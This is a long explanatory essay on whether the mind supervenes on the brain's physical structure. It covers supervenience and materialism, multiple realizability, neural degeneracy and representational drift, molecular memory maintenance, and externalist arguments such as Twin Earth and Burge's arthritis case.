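# Is the mind fixed by the brain's physical structure? Microstructure, access, context and materialism

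## What it means for the mind to be fixed by physical structure

Hardly anyone disputes that a person's mental life depends on the body, and above all on the brain. Philosophers of mind disagree about how complete this dependence is, and they often state the disagreement through an imaginary case. Suppose two people are physical duplicates, meaning that every atom in one has a counterpart in the other, in the same place and the same state. They must have the same height, blood pressure and scars, but they can differ in birthplace or bank balance, since those depend on things outside their bodies. The question is whether they must also have the same beliefs, desires and pains.

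Physical structure might fix some aspects of the mind but not others. The content of a mental state is what the state is about, so the belief that water is wet has content about water. The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like to have it, such as the throb of a toothache or the look of a red wall. Many states have both, since someone who sees a red wall takes there to be a wall ahead and the wall also looks a certain way to them. A philosopher can consistently hold that physical duplicates always feel the same but sometimes think about different things, so an argument about content does not automatically apply to experience.

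This question is part of an older dispute over materialism, the view that everything, minds included, is physical or wholly determined by the physical. Daniel Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), uses "materialism" and "physicalism" interchangeably, though "materialism" is the older word. It entered English in the late seventeenth century, when "matter" meant inert stuff that takes up space. Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, members of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, introduced "physicalism" in the 1930s. Modern materialists accept forces such as gravity, which are physical but are not matter in that older sense.

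Dualism is the view that minds or mental properties are over and above the physical. A substance dualist believes that non-physical things, such as souls, do the thinking. A property dualist believes that only physical things exist, but that some of them, such as people, have mental properties wholly distinct from their physical ones.

### Supervenience

Philosophers wanted a more precise way to talk about dependence than the phrase "over and above", and most came to use the word "supervenience", which Donald Davidson brought into the philosophy of mind in *Mental Events* (1970). In general, A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without some difference in B. Davidson held that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental descriptions of events with physical ones. To keep the mind tied to the physical without such laws, he suggested that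 mental characteristics supervene on physical characteristics. He explained this in two ways: two events cannot be alike in all physical respects and differ in some mental respect, and an object cannot change mentally without changing physically. David Lewis later shortened the idea to "no difference of one sort without differences of another sort", a phrase that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* takes from his 1986 book.

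Lewis's example is a picture made of dots on a grid. The picture as a whole may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or a blank at each point. Two pictures with the same dots in the same places cannot differ in symmetry, so the symmetry supervenes on the dots. The reverse does not hold, because swapping every dot for a blank and every blank for a dot leaves the picture exactly as symmetrical as before. Materialists think mental facts are related to physical facts roughly as the symmetry is related to the dots.

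The idea applies to individuals or to everything at once, and much of the debate about duplicates turns on which. Let P(x) stand for everything physical about the inside of an individual x, and M(x) for everything mental about x. Local supervenience is the claim that a person's mental states cannot differ unless something inside that person's body differs. In symbols, for any possible individuals x and y:

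if P(x) = P(y), then M(x) = M(y).

Global supervenience is the claim that two whole worlds cannot differ mentally unless they differ physically somewhere. A "world" in this sense is a complete way things could have been, across all of space and history. With P(w) and M(w) for all the physical and all the mental facts of a world w, the claim is that for any possible worlds w and v:

if P(w) = P(v), then M(w) = M(v).

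Local supervenience implies global supervenience. If two worlds are physically identical, each person in one has an internal physical duplicate in the other, and the local claim implies that the duplicates are also mentally identical. The converse fails for any property that depends on a thing's relations to other things. Being the tallest person alive supervenes globally on the physical facts, because who is tallest can't change without a physical difference somewhere. It does not supervene locally, because a duplicate of the tallest person might live among taller people. Many philosophers think the same is true of some thoughts, so they reject the local claim but keep the global one. They think this largely because of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth case, in which duplicates in different environments use the word "water" for different liquids.

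Writers on supervenience differ in what they count as a person's physical properties. Jaegwon Kim, who did much of the formal work on the notion, pointed out that a claim about individuals can still allow for their surroundings if a person's relations to outside things count among the person's physical properties. This is legitimate, but it changes the claim. If P(x) includes being in contact with H2O, two people alike molecule for molecule may differ in P(x), and the formula no longer settles whether they must be mentally alike. If P(x) includes living in a world with a particular complete physical make-up, the local claim becomes the global one.

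### Supervenience is weaker than identity

Two properties can be related in this way and still be distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of perfect spheres. A sphere's surface area A and its volume V are different properties, but because A³ = 36πV², no two spheres can differ in one without differing in the other.

The link between physical and mental states probably runs in only one direction. An octopus and a human might both be in pain although their nervous systems differ greatly. If being in pain were identical with some property of human neurons, the octopus could not be in pain. Supervenience is compatible with both being in pain, because it requires only that any mental difference come with a physical one, so beings that differ physically can still share a mental state. Multiple realizability is the possibility that one kind of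 mental state has different physical bases in different beings or at different times.

Stoljar makes a similar point with a court of law. It is hard to identify the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit with any physical object, since the court could outlast its building and all its present judges. A materialist can accept this, because it is enough that nothing about the court could have been different without a physical difference somewhere in what people did, said or wrote. Davidson also said explicitly that supervenience does not entail that the mental can be reduced to the physical by law or definition.

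### Why a law of nature is not enough

Supervenience means that two things cannot differ mentally without differing physically, and how far this supports materialism depends on how strong the "cannot" is. In metals at a given temperature, electrical and thermal conductivity rise and fall together, a regularity known as the Wiedemann–Franz law. Given that law, two pieces of metal at the same temperature cannot differ in one conductivity without differing in the other. But if the laws of nature could have been different, as most people suppose, two such pieces could have differed in only one.

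A dualist can accept that physical duplicates have the same experiences. Suppose that, in addition to the laws of physics, there are laws that attach a certain experience to a certain brain state. Duplicates will then match mentally in every world where those laws hold. But the experiences are still an extra ingredient, because under other laws the same brains could have existed without them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone, including followers of Descartes, accepts supervenience of the mental in some form, but they disagree about how strong it is. Saul Kripke illustrates the difference between materialism and dualism with a god who has settled all the physical facts. For the materialist, this god would have nothing left to do, while for the dualist he would still have to lay down the laws that link brains to experiences.

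So materialism needs a "cannot" that holds whatever the laws linking mind and brain might have been. One natural definition, though slightly too strong, is that any possible world physically just like ours is just like ours in every respect. This makes materialism a claim about our world and not about every possible world, as most materialists intend. But imagine a world with all the physical things ours has, plus one experience that affects nothing and belongs to nobody. Philosophers call such an experience epiphenomenal ectoplasm. That world matches ours physically but differs from it mentally, so the definition implies that it is impossible, whereas materialists want to say only that it is not our world.

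Frank Jackson's repair has become the usual one. A minimal physical duplicate of our world contains everything physical in ours and nothing more than those physical things require. Materialism is then the claim that any minimal physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate in every respect. The ghostly world is no longer a problem, because the added ghost means it is not a minimal duplicate.

A course handout, *A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* (2007), lays out Jackson's argument that this captures materialism exactly. If a minimal physical duplicate differs from our world, our world must contain something the duplicate lacks, because the duplicate has nothing extra. The two match physically, so that something is non-physical and materialism is false. Conversely, if materialism is false, our world contains something non-physical. A minimal duplicate would leave it out and so would not match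 our world in every respect.

The step "would leave it out" is weak because it assumes that non-physical things never follow necessarily from physical ones. Necessitation dualism denies this. Its defenders hold that mental facts are entirely distinct from physical facts, but that the physical facts could not obtain without them. On their view, a minimal duplicate of our world would have all our experiences, so Jackson's test would count a kind of dualism as materialism. Kit Fine's example of Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates shows why one might take this view seriously. Socrates could not exist without the set, yet a man and a set seem to be very different sorts of thing.

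Some philosophers reply that necessitation dualism makes no sense, because distinct things cannot be necessarily connected. According to Stoljar, a larger number concede that supervenience is too weak to define materialism and look for a stronger relation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* reports that they now tend to appeal to grounding, in which one fact obtains in virtue of another.

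"Blockers" pose another problem for Jackson's test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience Physicalism*, Stoljar describes a world where a physical condition produces pain unless some further property blocks it. Minimal duplicates contain no blockers, so this world passes the test, even though its physical facts do not quite guarantee its pains. Stoljar considers it an open question how to treat the case.

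The formula is still useful. Nearly everyone in the debate treats it as something materialism requires, even if materialism also requires more. A single minimal duplicate of our world that differed from it mentally would refute materialism. But because the formula compares whole worlds, it does not require two people who match internally to match mentally.

The word "physical" is hard to define, a problem known as Hempel's dilemma after the philosopher Carl Hempel. If "physical" means what current physics describes, materialism is very likely false, because current physics is very likely incomplete. If it means what some future physics will describe, nobody yet knows what materialism means, and minds might even be among the basic items of that physics. Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, tries to avoid the dilemma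 by comparing theories instead of things. In his version of materialism, today's sciences, including psychology, supervene on current physics and will continue to supervene on later physics as it improves. The dilemma matters less for duplicate people than for materialism in general, because a match in every molecule, ion and electric field is already very demanding, whatever physics comes to include.

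### Banknotes and duplicates

Physical duplicates can differ in some of their properties. If a forger copied a genuine banknote down to the last electron, the two notes would have the same weight and colour, and no machine that examined only the notes could tell them apart. The copy would still be counterfeit, because a criminal made it rather than a central bank. Weight and colour are intrinsic properties, which a thing has because of how it is in itself, whatever surrounds it. Being genuine money is an extrinsic property, because it depends on the note's origin and on the institutions around it.

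Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, noted a circle in which duplicates are defined as things with the same intrinsic properties, and intrinsic properties as those that never differ between duplicates. He broke the circle by starting from perfectly natural properties, the basic respects in which things can resemble one another. He expected physics to supply a list of them complete enough for actual things. Local supervenience is then the claim that a person's mental properties are intrinsic, like a banknote's weight and unlike its being money.

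The banknote also illustrates the difference between causal and constitutive dependence. The printing press caused the pattern of ink on the paper, but the pattern would be the same if something else had produced it. The central bank's act of issuing the note is part of what makes it money, and no rearrangement of the ink could replace that act. Dependence is constitutive when one thing is part of what makes another the thing it is. A thing can depend in this way on its internal parts as well as on things outside it. For example, hydrogen and oxygen make up water without being an earlier cause of it.

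We can test whether an outside factor matters causally or constitutively by varying it while holding everything inside the person fixed. Coffee makes people alert by changing their brains, and a person whose brain had reached the same state without coffee would presumably be just as alert. Upbringing, weather and conversation also shape minds by changing brains, and a defender of local supervenience can accept all of these cases. Only a mental difference without any difference inside the person would count against local supervenience.

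Davidson's remark about two events compares separate things, while his remark about an object that alters compares one thing with itself at an earlier time. Applied to a person, the second remark means that if someone stops believing something between Monday and Tuesday, something physical has changed as well. "Fixed" in this debate means determined, so both the belief and the brain can change. Similarly, if the dots in a picture change every second, the dots at each second still determine the picture's symmetry at that second.

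If local supervenience is true, a person's history, too, affects their present mind only through the traces it has left in the body. The banknote is different, because its origin affects what it is now even though that origin has left no trace that could distinguish the note from the forgery.

### What supervenience leaves open

McGinn, in *Again, Supervenience*, complains that the bare claim that the mind supervenes on the brain is nearly empty. Two hundred years ago anatomists knew little more than the brain's overall shape, and a plastic model can have that shape without having a mind. Other properties, such as the brain's colour, seem irrelevant. We want to know which physical properties fix the mind. McGinn's demand for detail is fair, but his proposal that philosophers ban the notion is too harsh, since it does separate people who disagree about whether physical duplicates must also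 be mental duplicates.

Kim illustrates the gap with a world exactly like ours except for one extra ammonia molecule in the rings of Saturn. Global supervenience applies only to worlds that match perfectly, so it allows that nobody in that world has a mind. Local supervenience rules this out, because the people there are internally just as they are here, but it wouldn't rule out mindlessness in a person with an extra electron in a toenail. Stoljar replies to the Saturn case that we know from other evidence that such molecules make no difference to anyone's mind, and that a definition of materialism need not contain this knowledge. That seems right, and it means that the evidence has to come from elsewhere, including neuroscience. Must two people match in every molecule to match mentally, or only in the connections between their nerve cells, or only in those cells' patterns of activity?

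A corresponding question about width is how much of the body and its surroundings to include. Terence Horgan proposed comparing regions of space instead of people, so that one can leave out an irrelevant part such as a toenail, or widen the region to include everything that matters in the surroundings. How wide the region must be may depend on whether the mental state is a thought about water or a toothache. Even a region of the right size may contain physical processes that play no part in anyone's mind, so a further question is what makes a process in the brain, or a note in a notebook, part of a particular person's mind.

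Minds change through thought and training as well as through drugs and injury. If the mind supervenes on the physical, every such change comes with a physical change. A dualist who believes in laws linking brain and mind expects the same, so the fact that minds change does not obviously favour either side.

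## How fine the physical detail must be: molecules, synapses or activity patterns

The claim that a toothache depends on the brain's molecules could mean that their arrangement is sufficient for it, so that anyone who matched the sufferer molecule for molecule would have the same toothache. It could also mean that this exact arrangement is necessary, so that nobody with a different arrangement could have that kind of toothache. Sufficiency, applied to every mental state, is local supervenience. Necessity is the converse, that if two people match mentally, so that M(x) = M(y), they also match physically, so that P(x) = P(y). The exact distribution of ink in one copy of *Middlemarch* is sufficient for it to contain that text, but not necessary, since other editions contain the same text in different type.

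Most of the debate is about descriptions coarser than P. Let C(x) be a partial description of someone's brain, such as a list of the synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) and their strengths. P(x) determines C(x), so if C is sufficient for a mental state, P is too, but P could be sufficient when C is not. Showing that C is not sufficient would take two brains that match in C but differ mentally, and showing that it is not necessary would take two that match mentally but differ in C. Most of the evidence concerns necessity, because no two brains have matched in every molecule, while many different brains seem to do the same things.

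### One kind of pain, many kinds of nervous system

In 1967, Putnam used multiple realizability to argue against the brain-state theorists, who held that each kind of mental state is identical with some kind of brain state. One of his examples was an octopus in pain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out, the brain-state theory covered every kind of mental state, so a single kind with two different physical bases would refute it.

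In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to psychology as a whole. He accepted that every mental event is a physical event, but denied that each kind of mental event matches a kind in physics. A law connecting a belief to physics would have to list many alternative physical states, and Fodor thought no physical science would treat such a list as a kind. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example of what a purely physical description would miss. An American who has just seen a car crash takes out a phone and presses 9 and then 1. We can predict the next key from what the person saw, knows and intends. A description of nerve firings and muscle contractions would cover only one of the many physical ways to learn the number and press the keys.

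These arguments address only whether a particular physical condition is necessary for a mental state. The philosopher Robert Richardson pointed out in 1979 that reducing psychology to physical science requires only one-way laws, which state that a certain physical condition is enough for a certain mental state. Such laws can hold even if other physical conditions also produce that state.

Kim replied that a kind with many different physical bases is not a proper scientific kind. In his view, science sorts things by their causal powers, and each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. If those states differ in their powers, "pain" covers several kinds under one name. Kim compared it to jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so test results for one give little reason to expect the same of the other. He allowed "local" reductions, which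 identify pain with one physical state in humans and another in octopuses. He also thought that materialists who accept multiple realizability must either deny that mental types are genuine properties that make a causal difference or identify them with physical types, a dilemma described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*.

Temperature is a problem for the general form of Kim's claim. A given volume of gas can have the same temperature with its molecules in indefinitely many arrangements, yet temperature is a standard example of a scientific property. The arrangements share a coarser physical property, the average kinetic energy of the molecules, which explains how the gas behaves. So a kind can have many different fine-grained bases and still be scientific if those bases have something relevant in common. It is an empirical question whether the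 various bases of pain do.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that different species do share kinds of brain state, and that philosophers had missed this by sorting mental states and brain states by different standards. Philosophers counted a human's pain and an octopus's pain as the same mental state, but treated any difference in anatomy as making a different kind of brain state. Neuroscientists, by contrast, map brain areas across species and study the visual system of macaques to learn about human vision, which would be pointless if the two species' brains had nothing important in common. If we apply the same standard to pains and brain states, the human and the octopus may share both when the standard is coarse and neither when it is fine.

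Lawrence Shapiro added a test for whether a physical difference is relevant. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not different realizations in any interesting sense, because the metal does not affect how they remove corks. But if two devices work in different ways, he argued, they may have little in common beyond the job they do. *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) defends multiple realizability against this criticism. On its account, a function is multiply realized when different things perform it in interestingly different ways and an independent classification puts those things in different kinds. Different mechanisms can converge on the same function, so a defender of multiple realizability need not rely on overly fine descriptions of brains to find differences.

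Bechtel and Mundale make a good objection to the claim that neuroscience has little to teach psychology, but their objection doesn't support the claim that a mental state requires a particular microstructure. A visual area in two monkeys counts as the same area despite trillions of molecular differences. John Bickle, who looks for common mechanisms at a lower level, notes that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice use the same molecular pathway to turn short-term memories into lasting ones, but these animals share types of molecule, not an arrangement of them.

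### Similar rhythms from different circuits

Neuroscientists use the word "degeneracy" for cases where different structures do the same job. They have studied it closely in a small cluster of nerve cells that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Some of these cells fire in a repeating three-part sequence called the pyloric rhythm, which has a cycle of about a second and a half in lobsters. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how precisely the circuit's settings must be tuned to produce this rhythm. They built a simplified model with three cells and seven synapses. Each cell came in five or six versions, and each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from no effect to enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 possible circuits.

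About 20 percent of the circuits fired in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent, every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and all but one of the synapses ranged over every strength tested. The exception was a synapse between two of the follower cells, which was almost always weak, as it is in the real animal. Even among circuits whose rhythms agreed to within 10 percent on all 15 features, most synapses varied over the whole range.

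So this rhythm does not require exact synaptic strengths, but it does require the right combinations, since nearly 98 percent of the circuits failed the stricter test. Some of the circuits had identical synaptic strengths but produced very different rhythms, because their cells had different electrical properties. In this model, then, a complete wiring diagram, even one that includes synaptic strengths, does not determine what the circuit does. A later simulation study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, fits with this, since "intrinsic" refers to the cells' own electrical properties.

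A model can show that different settings would work without showing that real animals use them. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulations can adequately show how nervous systems are built. Measurements in real animals have since strengthened the case that their settings do differ. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) reports that many of the important settings vary two- to sixfold in the real circuit.

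Marder also reports that crabs with different settings cope well with large changes in temperature and acidity, but that their rhythms break down under extreme conditions, exposing the underlying differences between animals. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls such hidden variation "cryptic". Hidden differences matter for minds too, because many mental states are partly dispositions. Two people might be equally calm on an ordinary day but differ in how easily they would panic, and we wouldn't call them mentally identical just because they had behaved the same so far. The crab and lobster work makes it plausible that a given mental state doesn't require exact synaptic strengths, but it can't show that any two animals match mentally, partly because a stomach rhythm isn't a mental state.

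### Activity that drifts while behaviour stays the same

Studies of representational drift count against the idea that a mental state requires a particular pattern of activity in particular cells, regardless of how the synapses produce it. In representational drift, the set of neurons that responds to a given place, smell or task changes gradually over days or weeks.

In a 2013 study, Yaniv Ziv, Mark Schnitzer and colleagues followed thousands of cells in the hippocampus of mice that repeatedly explored a familiar environment. The hippocampus is important for memory and navigation, and many of its cells fire mainly when the animal is in one particular spot. Each day a different set of cells fired this way, and any two days' sets overlapped by only about 15 to 25 percent. The cells in the overlap kept their preferred spots and were enough to preserve accurate information about the mouse's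 location. In 2017 Laura Driscoll, Christopher Harvey and colleagues found a larger change in the parietal cortex of mice that had learned to steer through a virtual maze. Over weeks, individual cells gained, lost or changed their relation to the task, though the mice continued to perform it. In 2021 Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues trained a computer classifier to identify smells from activity in a mouse's olfactory cortex. After 32 days its performance on the same smells had fallen close to chance.

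The mouse still knows which way to turn in the maze, so its knowledge apparently doesn't require the same cells to respond in the same way. This is multiple realizability within one animal over time, which Ned Block and Terence Horgan had discussed on philosophical grounds. The conclusion is less certain for experience than for knowledge, since nobody can tell whether a lemon smells exactly the same to a mouse a month later. Drift is also compatible with a stable pattern at a coarser level. Driscoll and colleagues found that the population as a whole carried stable information about the task for more than a week, although the responses of individual cells had changed.

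Drift is consistent with the view that the total microstructure fixes the mind. When a cell stops responding to a place, something physical about the cell or its inputs has changed, so the mouse on Friday is not a physical duplicate of the mouse on Monday.

### Memories that outlast their molecules

Francis Crick raised a similar problem about molecules in 1984. Cells break down and replace nearly all their molecules apart from DNA within days, weeks or at most a few months, but a person can remember a childhood address for 70 years. Crick suggested that the molecules responsible for memory might work in groups. Suppose two of them form a pair, each can be switched on or off, and an enzyme switches on a molecule only when its partner is already on. When one wears out, a new molecule replaces it in the "off" state, and the enzyme switches it on because its partner is still on. The pair can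 stay on indefinitely, even after both original molecules have been replaced.

In 2024 Panayiotis Tsokas, André Fenton, Todd Sacktor and colleagues proposed a mechanism of this general kind. PKMζ is an enzyme that strengthens synapses and stays active without a continuing signal. KIBRA is a protein that tags recently active synapses and holds PKMζ there. *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* reports that a peptide that blocks the bond between the two disrupts day-old and month-old spatial memories in mice, while an inactive version leaves day-old memories intact. The individual molecules survive for much less than a month, so the bond must keep re-forming.

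How it does so is still uncertain. According to the model in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions*, simple pairs separate and the cell quickly clears away the molecules, so pairs alone could not keep the levels high. The proteins are also predicted to form complexes of six, which might be able to replace one member while the rest stay in place. In *Generating models for isoform-specific PKM-KIBRA interactions with BIFC, stabilization and AlphaFold 3*, Amoah, Dunn and colleagues (2026) also pursue the idea that persistently active enzymes maintain synaptic strength, an idea their group has tested in sea slugs.

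If a cell replaces a worn-out molecule with another of the same type in the same place and state, the person remains a physical duplicate of their earlier self. Crick's puzzle about turnover therefore shows only that a memory does not need the same individual molecules. It might still need exactly the same type of arrangement. Mice that lack the gene for PKMζ provide better evidence against that stronger requirement. Tsokas and colleagues found that these mice can still form long-term memories, because related enzymes take over, and that the blockers have no effect on those memories. The amount of a molecule can still matter. *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family*, a review, notes that spatial memory suffers in mice both when researchers delete KIBRA and when they raise its level about two and a half times.

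### A survey of memory researchers

In 2016 a prominent review declared a clear consensus that the brain stores memories in specific groups of synapses. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) agreed that most studies support a role for synapses but found that conclusive evidence was still missing. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed neuroscientists on this question. Of the 312 people who responded, 33 had published research on the physical traces of memory and 279 were listed in the booklets of a computational neuroscience conference. The survey was completed by 230 of them.

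Of the respondents, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular or subcellular details. They agreed much less about how finely one would have to examine a brain to read a memory from it. Most thought that the atomic details of molecules could be ignored and that structures about 500 nanometres across could not, but there was no consensus between those limits. A majority thought that at least some molecules' types and locations would have to be measured. This is compatible with the majority view of memory, because the strength of a synapse depends partly on how many receptor molecules it has and where they are.

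Of the respondents, 45.6 percent agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a complete snapshot of a brain's structure, molecules included, and 32.1 percent disagreed. Respondents also estimated the chance that a brain preserved under ideal conditions by an existing method would retain enough information for someone to decode at least some memories. The median estimate was 41 percent, but the answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. Expertise in memory made no significant difference.

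The survey measures opinion, and its response rates were low, at 12.1 percent for the memory specialists and 7.3 percent for the conference group. Its questions were also about reading a memory, which may require more than the memory itself does. When respondents chose what a reader would need besides the snapshot, 43 percent selected information about the animal's experiences and mental states. A coded message is fully present in the ink on a page, but nobody can read it without the key. Similarly, these respondents may think a reader needs more information even if the memory depends only on the brain's present structure.

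There is more agreement that a stored memory does not need continuous activity. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point to surgery in which doctors cool patients deeply and stop their circulation. The brain falls electrically silent, but the patients wake with their old memories. Nobody supposes, however, that a conscious experience such as a toothache continues through the silence. The level of physical detail that matters may therefore differ between standing states, such as knowing an address, and states that unfold over time, such as feeling pain.

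### The case for biochemical detail

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that describing the brain by its synapses and activity leaves out too much. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that Putnam underestimated how far a function restricts the materials that could perform it. A mousetrap can be made of many materials because its job is simple, but the brain evolved without a clean separation between signalling and staying alive, so the same chemicals often serve both. Nitric oxide, one of Cao's examples, affects many neuronal functions. It diffuses freely through cell membranes instead of crossing a synapse, so any substitute for a neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places.

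One of Cao's targets is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's brain cells one at a time with silicon devices, each of which responds to every input exactly as the original cell did. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems odd that consciousness could fade with no outward sign, so many philosophers conclude that the silicon brain would be conscious. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, collects the objections. Block thinks the argument begs the question, because if consciousness depends on the material, it would change during the operation. Cao and others doubt that a silicon part could respond exactly as a neuron does. Seth adds that neurons seem to fire some spikes to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, so a cell's signals depend partly on its metabolism.

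Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He uses it to argue that today's kinds of computer are unlikely to be conscious. He grants that the examples do not disprove the possibility of a conscious silicon brain, but thinks they remove the presumption in its favour. His positive case, which is more speculative, relies on the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and that this activity grew out of the body's need to regulate itself. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth is probably mistaken to rely on that theory. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

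According to Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Cao thinks biology matters because nothing else could perform the same functions, whereas Block thinks it contributes to consciousness in a way that goes beyond any function it performs. Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* raises a difficulty for each kind of view. Anyone who holds the first must name an ability that consciousness requires and that other materials could never provide, but most of the leading scientific candidates, such as integrating large amounts of information, don't seem to be limited to biology. Anyone who holds the second must accept that two beings could learn, talk and plan equally well and yet differ in whether they are conscious, which is possible but makes consciousness oddly irrelevant to psychology. Schwitzgebel also thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence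 if, among all the intelligent species that have probably evolved in the universe, only those with our chemistry were conscious.

Pelczar argues that a brain's internal wiring does not matter at all. On his view, a system that turned the same inputs into the same outputs as a human brain would have the same mind, even if it looked up each response in a gigantic set of spreadsheets. Few philosophers accept this, and most who define mental states by their causes and effects also require the right internal organization.

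Cao's argument best supports the claim that coarse descriptions of the brain are not enough. If nitric oxide alters what neurons do, two brains with the same wiring could work differently because the gas spreads differently in each. The argument gives much less support to the idea that a mental state requires one exact microstructure. The lobster circuits that vary so widely are all made of living cells and much the same chemicals. Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao cites, similarly argues that a function can depend on living material and still be realized in many ways within it. This leaves open whether silicon could support a mind, but two people can clearly differ in a great many molecules and still share a belief or a kind of pain.

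None of this tests whether the total microstructure is enough to fix the mind. The dispute over chemistry doesn't threaten that claim, because nitric oxide, protective spikes and the electrical properties of single cells are all inside the body, and a molecule-for-molecule duplicate would share them all.

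## Thoughts that depend on the thinker's surroundings and history

Content externalism is the view that what some thoughts are about depends partly on things outside the thinker's body, so two people who match in every molecule could be thinking about different things. If this view is true, local supervenience fails for at least some beliefs, desires and other states that we identify by their content. The best-known arguments for externalism use imaginary duplicates who live among different substances, live among people who use a word differently, or have different pasts.

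### Water on Twin Earth

Putnam argued that two common assumptions about meaning cannot both be true. One is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. He took psychological states, as traditionally understood, to be "narrow", meaning that a person could be in one whatever else existed. Being jealous of a neighbour is not a narrow state, because it requires a neighbour. If both assumptions were true, two people in the same narrow state would have to use a word for the same things.

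Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, describes Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes and rivers looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but instead of H2O it is a compound whose long formula Putnam shortens to XYZ. The story is set in 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, and his duplicate, on Twin Earth, have the same feelings and the same words running through their heads. So Putnam holds everything internal fixed and varies the liquid. He claims that Oscar's word "water" applies only to H2O and his twin's only to XYZ, although their scientists would take about fifty years to discover this.

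Putnam denies that the word "water" covered both liquids in 1750, because of how we explain such words. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as this. If the glass turns out to hold gin, she withdraws the explanation. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a question for science, and the answer may come long after people start using the word. On this account, an English speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that nobody could yet correct.

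Human bodies contain a lot of water, so Oscar and his twin cannot really be physical duplicates. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. In it, only experts can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones, and Twin Earth has swapped both the metals and their names. Two ordinary speakers with neither metal in their bodies could match exactly and yet mean different metals by "aluminium", because they rely on the experts around them. Similarly, Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms because he relied on people who knew about trees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives a real case. British and American English swap the words "chicory" and "endive", so a Briton and an American who cannot tell the two plants apart could be alike in all relevant internal respects and still refer to different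 plants.

Putnam concluded that "meanings" just "ain't in the head", but he was writing about words, and he even said that the twins were in the same psychological state. McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended the argument to beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* explains. When we report that Oscar believes that water is wet, the words after "that" give the content of his belief. If "water is wet" means different things to Oscar and his twin, and each sincerely uses it to express what he believes, then their beliefs have different contents. Oscar's belief is true if water is wet, and his twin's is true if XYZ, which philosophers call "twater", is wet. We identify beliefs by their contents, so the twins have different beliefs.

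A defender of local supervenience could try to block this step by arguing that the twins share one thought and apply it to different liquids. Suppose Alfred looks at a sound apple and believes that it is wholesome. If he had instead seen an identical-looking apple with a rotten core, his belief would have been false, but he would arguably have thought the same thing about a different apple. Putnam encouraged this reading of the twins by suggesting that "water" has a hidden reference to the stuff around here. In *Other Bodies* (1982), Burge accepts this view of Alfred but rejects it for the twins. Unlike "here", the English word "water" does not change what it picks out when the speaker moves. An astronaut from Earth who landed on Twin Earth and called the lake "water" would be wrong. Burge therefore concludes that the twins differ in how they think of the liquid as well as in which liquid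 they think about.

### Arthritis and the language community

In *Other Bodies* and Putnam's paper, thoughts differ because nature differs. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) holds nature fixed as well and varies only how other people speak. In his example, a patient has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes, falsely, that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, he is surprised, but gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

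Burge then imagines that the man lives through the same physical history up to the moment he speaks to the doctor. He has the same diseases, pains and habits of speech, and he hears the same words at the same times. But in this version, doctors and dictionary writers also use "arthritis" for various rheumatic ailments outside the joints. The word there does not mean arthritis, and the man has no other word that does. Burge finds it hard to see how he could have picked up the notion, so he has no beliefs about arthritis. His belief about his thigh concerns a broader condition, which later writers call "tharthritis", and it is true.

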